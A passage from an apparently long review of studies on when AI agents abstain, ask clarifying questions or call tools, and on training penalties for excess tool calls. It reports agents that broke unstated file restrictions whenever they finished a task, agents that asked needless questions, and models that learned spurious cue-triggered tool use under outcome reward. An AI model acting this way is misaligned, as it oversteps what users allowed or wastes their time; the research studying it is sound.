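Xie and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the same final question after up to eight earlier ones. After answerable questions, the model became less likely to abstain on the final one, but after unanswerable questions its abstention held steady or improved slightly. Cost per correct response rose in every case, though some increase is inevitable because the model has a longer conversation to read.

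Simple instructions helped more here than with the broken tool. In six models, telling the model that a question might be unanswerable, showing it examples or having it check first raised correct abstentions from 50% to between 60 and 63%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points, and cost per correct response also fell. Like Claude Haiku 4.5 before it knew the scoring, these models had been searching partly because they hadn't been told they could stop.

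### Agents that stop too soon

Other agents stop searching when more searching would still help. *CAVEAT* (2026) sent shopping agents to websites designed to steer them towards worse purchases. In all 50 of its failures on the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable product when there was a better one further on. Stopping at the first good option is sensible when the order is neutral, but here the seller controlled the order. Search agents trained by reinforcement learning can have the same fault. On SeekBench, a test cited in *DoGBench* (2026), such agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

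Some models are good at deciding whether to search at all. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the questions they couldn't answer from memory and on only 2 of the 200 they could. A Mistral model did not search on any of those 200, but it searched on only 20% of the questions that required it.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on long research questions and found that neither the number of searches nor the amount of text they took in predicted accuracy. If anything, the more accurate agents were cheaper to run. Agents rarely repeated a search, but doing so predicted failure.

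## Asking a person about facts that do and do not change the plan

An agent can learn some facts only by asking a person. If it is planning routes, for example, the dispatcher may know that one driver has to be back by ten, even though neither the request nor the records mention it. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a test called Ask2Decide to find out whether agents ask about the facts that matter.

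The test has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The agent gets a short request, a set of records that are incomplete or out of date, and a solver, which is a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has a few notes about today that are missing from the records. Each note is about a single object. The operator answers only questions about particular objects, so an agent that asks whether there are any other constraints learns nothing. The operator sends at most 15 messages, and the agent knows that only its first plan counts.

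### A price that changes the profit but not the blend

The solver can find the best plan with and without each fact, which lets Tang and colleagues calculate what not knowing the fact could cost. They start by giving every plan a loss. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. The loss of any other plan is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that hasn't asked about a fact must commit to a plan $x$ without knowing whether the records are right. The regret is the loss that the safest plan can still incur:

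$$\text{regret} = \min_x \max\{L_{\text{records}}(x),\; L_{\text{changed}}(x)\},$$

where $L_{\text{records}}$ is the plan's loss if the records are right and $L_{\text{changed}}$ is its loss if the hidden fact holds.

Suppose the shortest route is 100 km but gets the driver back after ten, and the best route that gets her back in time is 107 km. If she has to be back by ten, the shorter route is unworkable and has a loss of 1, while the longer route has no loss. If she doesn't have to be back by ten, the longer route has a loss of 0.07. The longer route is therefore the safest plan, and the regret is 0.07.

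Regret differs from the value of information because it doesn't use probabilities. But if the regret is zero, the same plan is best in both cases, so asking only which case holds is useless, however likely the change is. If the regret is positive, the answer could improve the plan, but asking may still not be worth the operator's time.

In one task, the agent chooses a blend of ingredients for candy, and the records have the wrong prices for glucose syrup and maltose. At the true prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. If glucose syrup still had its recorded price, the best profit would be $3,250, so the new price costs the company $450. The best blend is the same at either price, so the company loses the $450 whether or not the agent asks, and the regret is zero. If maltose still had its recorded price, the best profit would be $5,110, a difference of $2,310. The maltose price also changes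 the best blend, and its regret is 0.093. This means that an agent that knew everything except the maltose price could choose a blend that fell short of the best by at most 9.3%, or about $260 at the true prices. The company would therefore lose most of the $2,310 even if the agent asked.

A fact can thus greatly affect the outcome and still be useless for making the choice. The price of glucose syrup changes how much the company earns, whereas the ET scan did not change the patient's prospects.

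Many of the facts that matter have what Tang and colleagues call a twin, a fact of the same form about another object that leaves the best plan unchanged. In a task about shared rides, one fact that matters is that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40. Its twin is that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. The 43 tasks contain 131 facts that matter and 95 twins. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds equally often, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn the twins less often.

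Whether a fact matters also depends on what the agent already knows. The same task has an unrecorded rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. The rule has zero regret on its own, but a regret of 0.141 once the agent knows the other hidden facts.

### What four models asked

Tang and colleagues ran four models with a simulated operator. The table shows what each model had learned before its first plan and the average loss of that plan. The last column gives the loss when the model received every hidden fact at the start.

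| Model | Questions per task | Facts that matter, learned | Twins learned | First plan unworkable | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

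When given all the facts, the models produced unworkable first plans on only 5 to 28% of tasks, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. Learning half the relevant facts is not enough, because each task has about three and missing one can ruin the plan. An agent with an independent 50% chance of learning each fact would learn all three in only one task out of eight.

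The three models that regularly asked questions learned the facts that matter only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than they learned the twins. They learned some facts without asking, because the operator sometimes volunteers one. If we count only the facts they asked about, the difference is 5 to 12 points.

On 17 large tasks, with many flights, ships or clients to keep track of, this small preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that matter and 39% of the twins. It could plan these tasks well when it had all the facts, with an average loss of 0.07, compared with 0.88 without them. The overall figures imply that on the other 26 tasks, most of them small, it learned about 62% of the facts that matter and 42% of the twins. The model therefore seems able to tell what matters when a problem is small, but not when there are dozens of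 objects to ask about.

The models also asked too little. Questions carried no penalty up to the limit, so an agent with messages left had no reason to stop asking while it might still be missing a relevant fact. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing and in effect relied on having its plans rejected. Two chances to revise cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62, but a dispatcher who had already sent the drivers out would not get those chances.

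### Whether an agent could know that a twin is useless

The twins are a stricter test than they should be, because their labels depend on information that the agent lacks. For most facts, Tang and colleagues compare only two possibilities, the recorded value and the true one. Suppose the best plan brings vehicle 2 back at 10:30. A new deadline of 10:40 doesn't affect the plan, but one of 10:15 would have made it unworkable. The agent doesn't know which deadline it will hear until it asks, so perhaps the question wasn't needless when the agent asked it, even though the answer didn't change the plan.

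A solver helps, though, because the agent can use it to draw up a provisional plan and calculate how far each deadline, price or capacity would have to move before another plan became better. If vehicle 1 would be late after a change of five minutes and vehicle 2 only after a change of an hour, it makes sense to ask about vehicle 1 first. Sometimes the agent can be certain that a fact won't change the plan. If no good plan uses a particular warehouse, for example, it doesn't matter whether that warehouse is closed. The agent would have to repeat these calculations as it learned more.

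Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions in this way, but they haven't tested an agent that does. We therefore don't know how large a gap between relevant facts and twins an ideal agent could show. The lack of any gap on the large tasks is still hard to excuse, because ranking facts by how easily each could change the plan should do better than chance.

The planning agents apparently didn't work out which facts could change the plan, and they left many useful questions unasked. None of this looks much like the desire for useless information in the box experiment.

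### Answers from people and from simulated operators

How much an agent needs to ask depends partly on how the operator answers. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, people often said only that it was wrong. They left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of such replies, compared with 7% for a language model given simple instructions to play the operator. Tang and colleagues then built a simulated operator that imitates the human replies, and it left out the fact in 48% of such replies. The results for the four models come from sessions with this simulated operator.

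Changing the operator made little difference to the main result. On 24 of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was unworkable 14 times with the simple operator and 16 times with the human-like one. When either operator gave all the facts at the start, the first plan was unworkable only once or twice. After revisions, 20 plans were optimal and 4 unworkable with the human-like operator, compared with 17 and 3 with the simple one. The model ran each task only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

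Real people may be easier to work with than these figures suggest. On 22 tasks, the first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 48% of runs with the simple operator. The participants had some help, including an optional tool that showed them which note a question was about, so a busy dispatcher might not do as well.

### Removing details from complete tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted details from complete tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. The tasks cover office work in a simulated company, repairs to real software and jobs that require several outside tools. To find out whether a missing detail mattered, they had agents attempt each version several times without being able to ask about it. They call a version critical if the agents always failed and benign if they always succeeded. Versions with mixed results fall in between. The agents then tried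 again with a simulated user who could supply the missing details.

Another model read the conversations and flagged three kinds of over-asking: redundant questions, which repeat an earlier one; unnecessary questions, whose answers are already in the request; and excessive questioning, meaning three or more questions that led to little improvement. The table gives a combined rate for the three. The last two columns cover only trials in which the agent asked at least one question.

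| Model | Asked on tool tasks | Asked on software repairs | Flagged for over-asking | Flagged for asking too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | not tested | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

Only GPT-5.2 was flagged more often for asking too much than for asking too little. The true rate of asking too little must be higher, since the last column leaves out agents that asked nothing. The flag for asking too much is also partly a hindsight label, because it depends on how the task turned out.

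On the tool tasks, being able to ask questions raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions (roughly 1.7 per trial, against 0.8). A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. On software repairs, GPT-5.2's readiness to ask looks more useful. Its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79%. However, part of GPT-5.2's gain may be regression to the mean. Before it could ask, it had failed every critical repair and solved all the others, which suggests that Pu and colleagues sorted the repairs by GPT-5.2's own results.

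GPT-5.2 only weakly distinguished details that mattered from those that didn't. On the office tasks, it asked questions in 74% of trials on critical versions and 58% of trials on benign ones. The instructions encouraged questions by stating that the task might lack critical information and telling the agent to ask for anything missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used incomplete office tasks from the same collection in a different set-up, where GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

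How the instructions described the user also changed how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked. Over 300 trials on the tool tasks, it asked 124 questions when the user was described as a busy executive, 186 with no description and 266 when the user was described as sitting there waiting to help. The answers raised the average share of each task completed by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points respectively. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. The model seems to have dropped its least useful questions first, which suggests some sense of what matters, though some of the questions it dropped for the busy executive were useful.

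### One question at a time or several at once

A person may prefer answering four questions together to being interrupted four times. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured this in *ClarEval* with eleven coding agents. They made three vague versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a requirement or replacing a precise term with a loose one, such as "organize" for "sort". Asking was clearly worthwhile on such problems, since GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89% of a set of clarified problems and 9% of the vague versions.

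The agents differed more in how many of the missing requirements they recovered than in how quickly they recovered them. GPT5-Coder recovered 95%, Claude Opus 4.1 93%, and CodeLlama-70B 39%. The average number of conversation turns needed to obtain a requirement ranged from 1.5 for GPT5-Coder to 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. This average excludes requirements that an agent never found, so CodeLlama-70B looks quick at 1.6 turns although it missed most of them.

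GPT5-Coder saved turns by putting several questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and only then ask about the sort order. Pu and colleagues treat bundled questions as a fault, because the user may answer only some of them. Bundling was the most common fault in their study, and the judging model found some defect of wording or form in 97% of the GPT-5.2 trials that included questions. Whether it is better to bundle questions or ask them one at a time presumably depends on how long the person takes to reply.

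Even the best coding agents asked many poor questions. To check their scoring, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 200 turns from GPT5-Coder and Claude Opus 4.1. It classed 111 of them as irrelevant, too vague or based on invented requirements. Some of these may have been sensible questions about details the original problem didn't specify. Every problem in the test was incomplete, so the test can't show how often the agents would question a user whose request was already clear.

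### Questions from newer agents

Stronger models still ask needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on web tasks described by simulated users in their own words. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs. Only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

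Not all of the 53% were needless. Some users had asked to review the result before the agent sent or booked anything, and many of the questions were requests for that approval. On tasks that only required finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. None of the other seven models asked in more than 5%.

Making GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting did not raise the average share of each task it completed, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%. But the simulated users often answered with wishes that were not in the original task, and the scoring was based on the original task, which weakens this evidence against asking. In contrast, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents that turn requests into database queries often stopped asking while the request was still ambiguous, and that making them ask more recovered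 much of the lost accuracy.

Agents ask least about restrictions that nobody has mentioned. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and several incomplete ones. The agents asked in 32% of runs when the request didn't state the goal, but in only 5% when it left out a restriction, such as which files were off limits. When a restriction was left out, they finished the work 77% of the time, and every time they finished, they broke the restriction. Much of this is under-asking only in hindsight, because a request with a missing restriction doesn't look incomplete, unlike one with a missing goal. An agent would have to suspect from the task itself that a restriction applies, for example because the task involves private data.

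How often an agent asks also depends on the program that runs the model. Huang and colleagues paired each model with four such programs. With one, the models asked in 27% of the incomplete runs on average, compared with 9 to 11% with the other three. Developers can therefore change an agent's rate of asking without any training, but changing it for the better is harder. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models guided by prompts alone either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

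## Penalising tool calls during training

Zeng and colleagues tracked how many tool calls models made during training when the reward depended only on the outcome, with no penalty for calls. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on worked solutions that use Python, then trained them by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a limit of 16 calls per problem. On competition problems set aside to check progress, the 7B model (about seven billion parameters) increased from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem.

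Zeng and colleagues consider this excessive because the trained models exceeded a ceiling, set for each problem at the most calls the model had needed for a right answer in 1,024 tries before the reinforcement learning. But a model that has learned to solve harder problems may well need more calls than before. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the original Qwen2.5-7B made 1.4 calls per problem and scored 10%, while the trained model made 4.5 and scored 40%, so some of the extra calls probably helped.

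The same reward also reduced calls in some cases. On school problems, the 32B model's calls per problem fell from 1.0 to 0.5, while its accuracy rose from 91% to 94%.

### When calls fall without a penalty

In image reasoning, rewarding only correct answers has nearly eliminated tool use. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) trained a model that could zoom in on part of a picture before answering. The 1,200 training questions were about positions in three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects is higher. At first the model used the zoom in about 20% of its attempts. After 80 training steps it used it in about 2%, and its accuracy had risen from 54.5% to 59.2%.

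Calls fell with other tools too. In *OpenThinkIMG*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets a model read the text in an image, outline objects or draw reference lines on a chart. They trained the model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. When Kim and colleagues used this system for questions about medical scans, again rewarding only right answers, tool use declined throughout training.

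Outcome-only reward can make tool calls more or less likely, depending on whether attempts with a call succeed more often than attempts without one. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one problem, five with a call and five without, and gets three of the first five right and two of the second. Half of all the attempts are right, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The attempts with a call average (3 − 2)/5 = +0.2 and the others −0.2, so training makes calls more likely.

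Python can check thousands of cases exactly, so attempts that call it probably have a clear edge on competition problems. Zooming in helped much less with the spatial questions. When Kim and colleagues banned the tool throughout training and testing, accuracy was 58.1%, only 1.1 points lower than without the ban. When they gave extra reward for right answers that used the tool, the model zoomed in on every attempt but reached only 59.9%.

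Each call also makes an attempt longer and gives the model more chances to go wrong, which Kim and colleagues suspect favours answering directly. Tool use fell even though they had tried to remove the usual bias towards short attempts, for example by leaving out attempts that ran past the turn limit instead of counting them as failures. Earlier training had also taught their model to zoom in, so it may have been dropping a habit that no longer earned reward on the new questions.

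The tool still seems to have helped the model learn. With an added term that kept its attempts varied, the model reached 62.9% accuracy with the tool and 57.8% without it, although by the end the model with the tool was zooming in on only about 3% of attempts.

### A charge of 0.05 per call

To test whether the missing price was to blame, Zeng and colleagues gave their outcome-trained models further training with a small query penalty. An attempt with $k$ calls now earned

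$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.05\,k & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

With at most 16 calls, a right answer always earned at least 0.2, so the model could never gain by giving a wrong answer to save calls.

Suppose the model is right with probability 0.90 without the tool. The average reward for answering directly is then 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If one call raises the probability to $p$, the average becomes 0.95$p$ − (1 − $p$), or 1.95$p$ − 1. This is more than 0.80 only if $p$ is above about 0.923, so the call has to raise accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points to increase the average reward. The required gain is smaller on hard problems, because a call reduces the reward only when the answer is right. A model that is right 20% of the time needs a gain of only about half a point. If the model is already right more than 97.5% of the time, a call lowers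 the average reward even if it guarantees a right answer.

Across school problems and two years of AIME, the penalty cut the average number of calls per problem from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7B model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for the 32B model. Zeng and colleagues report that average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the 7B model and rose by 0.9 for the 32B model, although the 32B model's scores on the individual test sets imply a gain of only about 0.6. The largest loss was on AIME 2024, where the 7B model fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. That is ten fewer right answers in 240 attempts at 30 problems, which could easily be chance. On school problems, the 7B model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 0.3 and still got 92% right.

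Besides adding the penalty, these runs compared 32 attempts at each problem instead of 16. In other runs, meant to find good settings for the new reward, the 7B model averaged 4.7 to 5.1 calls on the same tests, hardly fewer than with outcome-only reward. Zeng and colleagues do not explain why these runs did not show the same reduction.

They also reduced calls through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same problem to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They preferred right answers with at most one call to answers with many. ReTool-32B, which had called Python the most in their earlier measurements, cut its calls by 83%, and its scores rose on all three tests. Qwen3-8B cut its calls by 23%. Its score rose from 86% to 90% on school problems and from 27% to 33% on AIME 2025, but fell from 43% to 33% on AIME 2024. All the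 pairs came from school problems, so a model could learn little from them about when a hard problem needs Python.

### A price changes what the best agent does

Trainers often add small rewards for intermediate steps to help a model learn faster, without meaning to change what it should finally do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this safely. The trainer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to each step the change in potential,

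$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), the additions along an attempt cancel except for the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is always zero, every attempt at a problem receives the same total, whatever path it took.

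A penalty for tool calls won't discourage them if it takes the form of potential-based shaping. Suppose the potential is −0.05 times the number of calls so far, and returns to zero once the agent answers. Each call then subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and the last step adds the full amount back. The total penalty is zero whether the agent makes six calls or none. The shaping may affect how quickly the model learns, but a perfectly trained agent would make as many calls as it would without the shaping.

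A real penalty on calls therefore changes the objective, and the trainer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for each call saved. A well-trained agent should then lose a little accuracy. If each of 100 skipped calls would have added one percentage point to the chance of a right answer, skipping them all loses one right answer on average. Only useless or harmful calls can be removed without lowering accuracy, so when a study reports far fewer calls and no loss, most of the removed calls were probably of this kind, or the test was too small to detect the loss.

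### How comparing attempts enlarges a small penalty

GRPO judges attempts only against others at the same problem, which can make a small penalty count as much as a wrong answer. Suppose every attempt in a group is right, half with no call and a reward of 1.00, and half with one call and a reward of 0.95. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1.00 - 0.975}{0.025} = +1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.95 - 0.975}{0.025} = -1.$$

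A group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and no penalty produces the same advantages. Lowering the penalty from 0.05 to 0.0005 would not change the advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

The penalty has little effect in a group that mixes right and wrong attempts. For example, a group might have one right attempt without a call, one right attempt with a call, and two wrong attempts, with rewards of 1, 0.95, −1 and −1. The advantages are then about +1.03, +0.97, −1.00 and −1.00, so the call lowers the advantage by only about 0.05, compared with 2 in the group where every attempt was right.

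This enlargement discourages calls more strongly where the model succeeds every time, which is partly what a trainer wants. But a right answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely as a whole, including its sound reasoning. Fang and Sun (2026) call this sign reversal in *AdaTIR*. When they trained a small model with a penalty inside the ordinary reward, training broke down after about 1,100 steps.

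Some training methods discard these groups, though plain GRPO does not. Zeng and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, as they describe it, drops every group in which the answers are all right or all wrong, so the example above could not arise. The model then learns nothing from the easiest problems, where calls are most clearly needless. Kim and colleagues describe the rule differently, as rejecting groups in which all the rewards are identical. The two versions are equivalent when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. If the reward also penalises calls, the second version keeps groups in which all the answers are right but the numbers of calls differ, and the enlargement returns.

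### Charges that depend on difficulty

Many recent penalties are attempts to improve on OTC-PO, which Hongru Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. OTC-PO rewards a correct answer more if it uses fewer calls, and its standard is the fewest calls in any correct attempt in the group. This standard can be too strict. If one attempt in sixteen guesses the answer correctly without searching, the standard for the other fifteen becomes zero calls. The standard also gets stricter as the model learns to make fewer calls.

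Fang and Sun report that OTC-PO lowers accuracy, but their evidence is weak. As a 1.5B model's tool calls on AIME 2025 fell from 2.3 to 1.1 per problem, its accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one correct answer out of 30.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, ran OTC-PO themselves and found clearer damage. A 4B model trained with it went from 2.9 calls to 0.8 on HotpotQA questions, and its success rate dropped from 45% to 31%. After 300 training steps, a 27B model had almost stopped calling tools, making 0.01 calls per attempt. But on GAIA, a set of long research tasks that require several tools, OTC-PO cut calls by 39 to 50% at three model sizes without lowering success, although for the 27B model Ye and colleagues had to use a version saved before it stopped calling tools.

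In AdaTIR, Fang and Sun charge for calls only on problems the model can already solve fairly often. If more than 20% of the attempts in a group are right, each right attempt with $k$ calls, out of a maximum of four, receives a penalty proportional to

$$\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{4}\right).$$

The first call adds 0.38 to this quantity and the fourth only 0.08, so the penalty discourages the first call most. A problem the model solves a quarter of the time counts as simple, as does one it always solves, so the penalty does not rise gradually as problems get easier.

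To prevent sign reversal, Fang and Sun normalise correctness and economy separately and then limit how much economy can count. In a group where half the attempts are right, a right attempt has an advantage of +1 for correctness, which the penalty can lower only to about +0.11. In an all-right group, correctness contributes nothing, and economy can raise or lower the advantage by at most 0.00009. Nearly all the pressure to save calls therefore comes from problems the model sometimes gets wrong. Training still reduced calls on easy problems as well. On school problems, the 7B model's average fell from 0.83 calls to 0.02, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%.

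The model trained with the penalty sometimes skipped tool calls it needed. Fang and Sun sorted the errors of the models trained with and without the penalty, leaving out problems that both failed. Missing tool calls accounted for 92% of the penalised model's errors on school problems and 27% on AIME, compared with 33% and 8% for the other model. In one case, the penalised model worked through a game of removing tokens from a pile by hand and made a mistake at a pile of three, where a short program would have got it right. The percentages are shares of the remaining errors, so they don't show that the number of errors from missing calls rose as steeply.

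Group success is only an indirect sign that a model can manage without the tool, because the right attempts may all have used it. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, therefore forbid tools in at least two of the sixteen attempts at each problem. Their method, EAPO, multiplies the reward by

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(k - k_{\min})},$$

where $d$ is the share of wrong attempts and $k_{\min}$ is the smallest number of calls in a right attempt. An attempt without any calls keeps its full reward. If every attempt is right, one call more than the minimum cuts the reward to 37%. If half are right, the reward falls only to 68%, and if one in ten is right, to 94%. When every attempt without the tool fails, $k_{\min}$ is at least one, so an attempt that makes only the calls it needs loses nothing.

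EAPO reduced searches much more than calculations. The 7B model averaged 2.08 calls per factual question, compared with 2.87 under plain GRPO, but 0.99 per mathematics problem, compared with 0.96. It still called a tool about once per school problem, although the untrained model solved 90% of these problems without tools. The tool-free attempts used in training came from a prompt modified to prohibit tools, so the model may have learned to do without them mainly when told to.

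Chen and colleagues also report higher accuracy than with GRPO, but not all of that gain can come from the penalty. EAPO also gives extra weight to words the model was unsure of in right answers and to words it was confident of in wrong ones. Removing this weighting alone lowered the score on one mathematics test from 90.0% to 86.6%, while removing the penalty alone lowered it to 87.6%.

### A budget for each task

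OTC-PO and EAPO take their standard for tool use from the model's own attempts, which change during training. Ye and colleagues instead set the standard before training. For each training task, another model reduces a successful solution to the shortest chain of necessary steps and lists the evidence those steps require. The chain's length is the task's budget $B$. The 300 training tasks had budgets of three to five calls, while the original solutions had used seven to twelve.

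The reward multiplies the value of the answer by a factor for economy:

$$R = \big[c + (1-c)\,b\,E\big]\cdot\big[1 + 0.5\tanh\!\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\big], \qquad u = \frac{k + k_{\text{repeat}}}{B} + (1 - E).$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $E$ is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found, and $k_{\text{repeat}}$ is the number of calls that repeat an earlier one, so the agent is penalised twice for those. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A wrong answer earns a little credit for evidence, but $b$ is small enough that a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one.

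The user can adjust how sparingly the agent calls tools, without retraining it, by choosing a tag for the prompt. During training, some prompts contain a "low effort" tag, with $\gamma$ = 1.5, and others a "high effort" tag, with $\gamma$ = 0.67. For example, if a task has a budget of four calls and the agent finds all the evidence and answers correctly in two, its reward is 1.32 under the low tag and 1.16 under the high one. With four calls the reward is 1 under either tag, and with eight it is 0.55 under the low tag and 0.71 under the high one.

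The evidence term protects against the collapse that affected OTC-PO, but it can reward needless calls. An agent that answers correctly from memory has found no evidence, so $u$ is 1 and it earns a reward of 1. It would earn more by making two calls to look up what it already knew. This matters little on tasks that require research, but it makes the formula poorly suited to training an agent to rely on its internal knowledge.

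Much of the reduction in calls on GAIA came from less repetition. Before training, the 9B model used all 20 permitted calls on 15.6% of its runs, almost always ending with a wrong answer. Under the low tag this fell to 1.4%, and that drop alone accounts for over half of the reduction. The agents in the broken-search experiment also searched until their actions ran out, and a penalty seems able to break this habit. But training removed some useful calls too: another model that labelled the removed calls judged 58% to be repeats, 20% to be otherwise uninformative and 21% to be necessary.

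The high tag did not reliably improve results. The 9B model succeeded on 43.8% of the GAIA tasks with the high tag and 39.8% with the low tag. The 4B model did equally well with both, and the 27B model did better with the low tag, at 57.4% against 54.7%.

### Charging only for calls a judge finds unnecessary

Rewarding only the outcome can also teach a model to make needless calls in response to a cue that accompanied tasks needing the tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need Python. In one run, they put a meaningless label resembling a web-index entry on every factual question. After training, the model's search rate on school arithmetic problems was 40.1% with the same label and 0.9% without it. Before training, the label had almost no effect.

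The association depended on how well the model had learned to use the tool. When the mathematics problems carried labels that suggested computer code, the model made few needless Python calls on factual questions, but it had also made little progress in mathematics during this training. When the cue was instead an instruction about answer format, the effect almost vanished if 70% or fewer of the training questions with that instruction were factual.

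Yang and colleagues then added a penalty based on the verdicts of a second model, GPT-5 Nano, which read the question and each call. With $c$ again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

$$r = c - 0.5\,n,$$

where $n$ is the number of calls the judge considered unnecessary. Searches on labelled mathematics problems fell to between 0 and 0.3% for all three cues they tested. With the web-index label, accuracy on the school problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%, and on harder ones from 53.4% to 55.2%.

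This design fits the problem better than a flat penalty per call, because in principle it doesn't penalise useful calls. In practice, which calls it penalises depends on the judge's definition of necessary. Under the judge's instructions, a call is necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, and double-checking is explicitly excluded. But a 7B model may need a calculator for a sum that a better model can do unaided, and checking a result can be worthwhile when an error would have serious consequences. The penalty is also so severe that a right answer with three calls judged unnecessary scores −0.5, less than a wrong answer with none.

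The results don't show whether the model still searches when it should. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on mathematics problems, where the ideal number of searches is zero, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would get the same perfect result. They also trained each version only once, for 30 steps.

### Hard tasks and unfamiliar ones

The table compares accuracy and the number of tool calls on difficult tests for four of the methods. The baseline for the flat charge, AdaTIR and EAPO is a model trained with outcome-only reward, but for CARE-PO it is the untrained model, so part of any gain there may come from reinforcement learning in general.

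| Method and model | Test | Right, without and with the penalty | Calls per task, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge, Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 35.8% | 4.5, 2.3 |
| Flat charge, Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 56.9%, 59.2% | 3.2, 1.5 |
| AdaTIR, Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 33.8%, 37.1% | 2.0, 1.5 |
| AdaTIR, Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 27.1%, 27.3% | 2.0, 1.6 |
| EAPO, Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 23.3%, 30.0% | 0.9, 1.0 |
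| EAPO, Qwen2.5-7B | MuSiQue (factual) | 17.5%, 22.0% | 3.1, 2.5 |
| CARE-PO, Qwen3.5-9B, low tag | GAIA | 40.2%, 39.8% | 8.3, 3.4 |
| CARE-PO, Qwen3.5-27B, low tag | GAIA | 51.3%, 57.4% | 10.7, 5.2 |

Only the flat penalty on the 7B model shows a sizeable drop in accuracy, and that could be due to chance. But these tests are too small to detect a moderate drop. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so EAPO's apparent gain on AIME 2024 is just two more correct answers. The case for penalties is stronger on easy problems, where AdaTIR and the flat penalty removed most calls with no sign of lower accuracy across more than a thousand questions.

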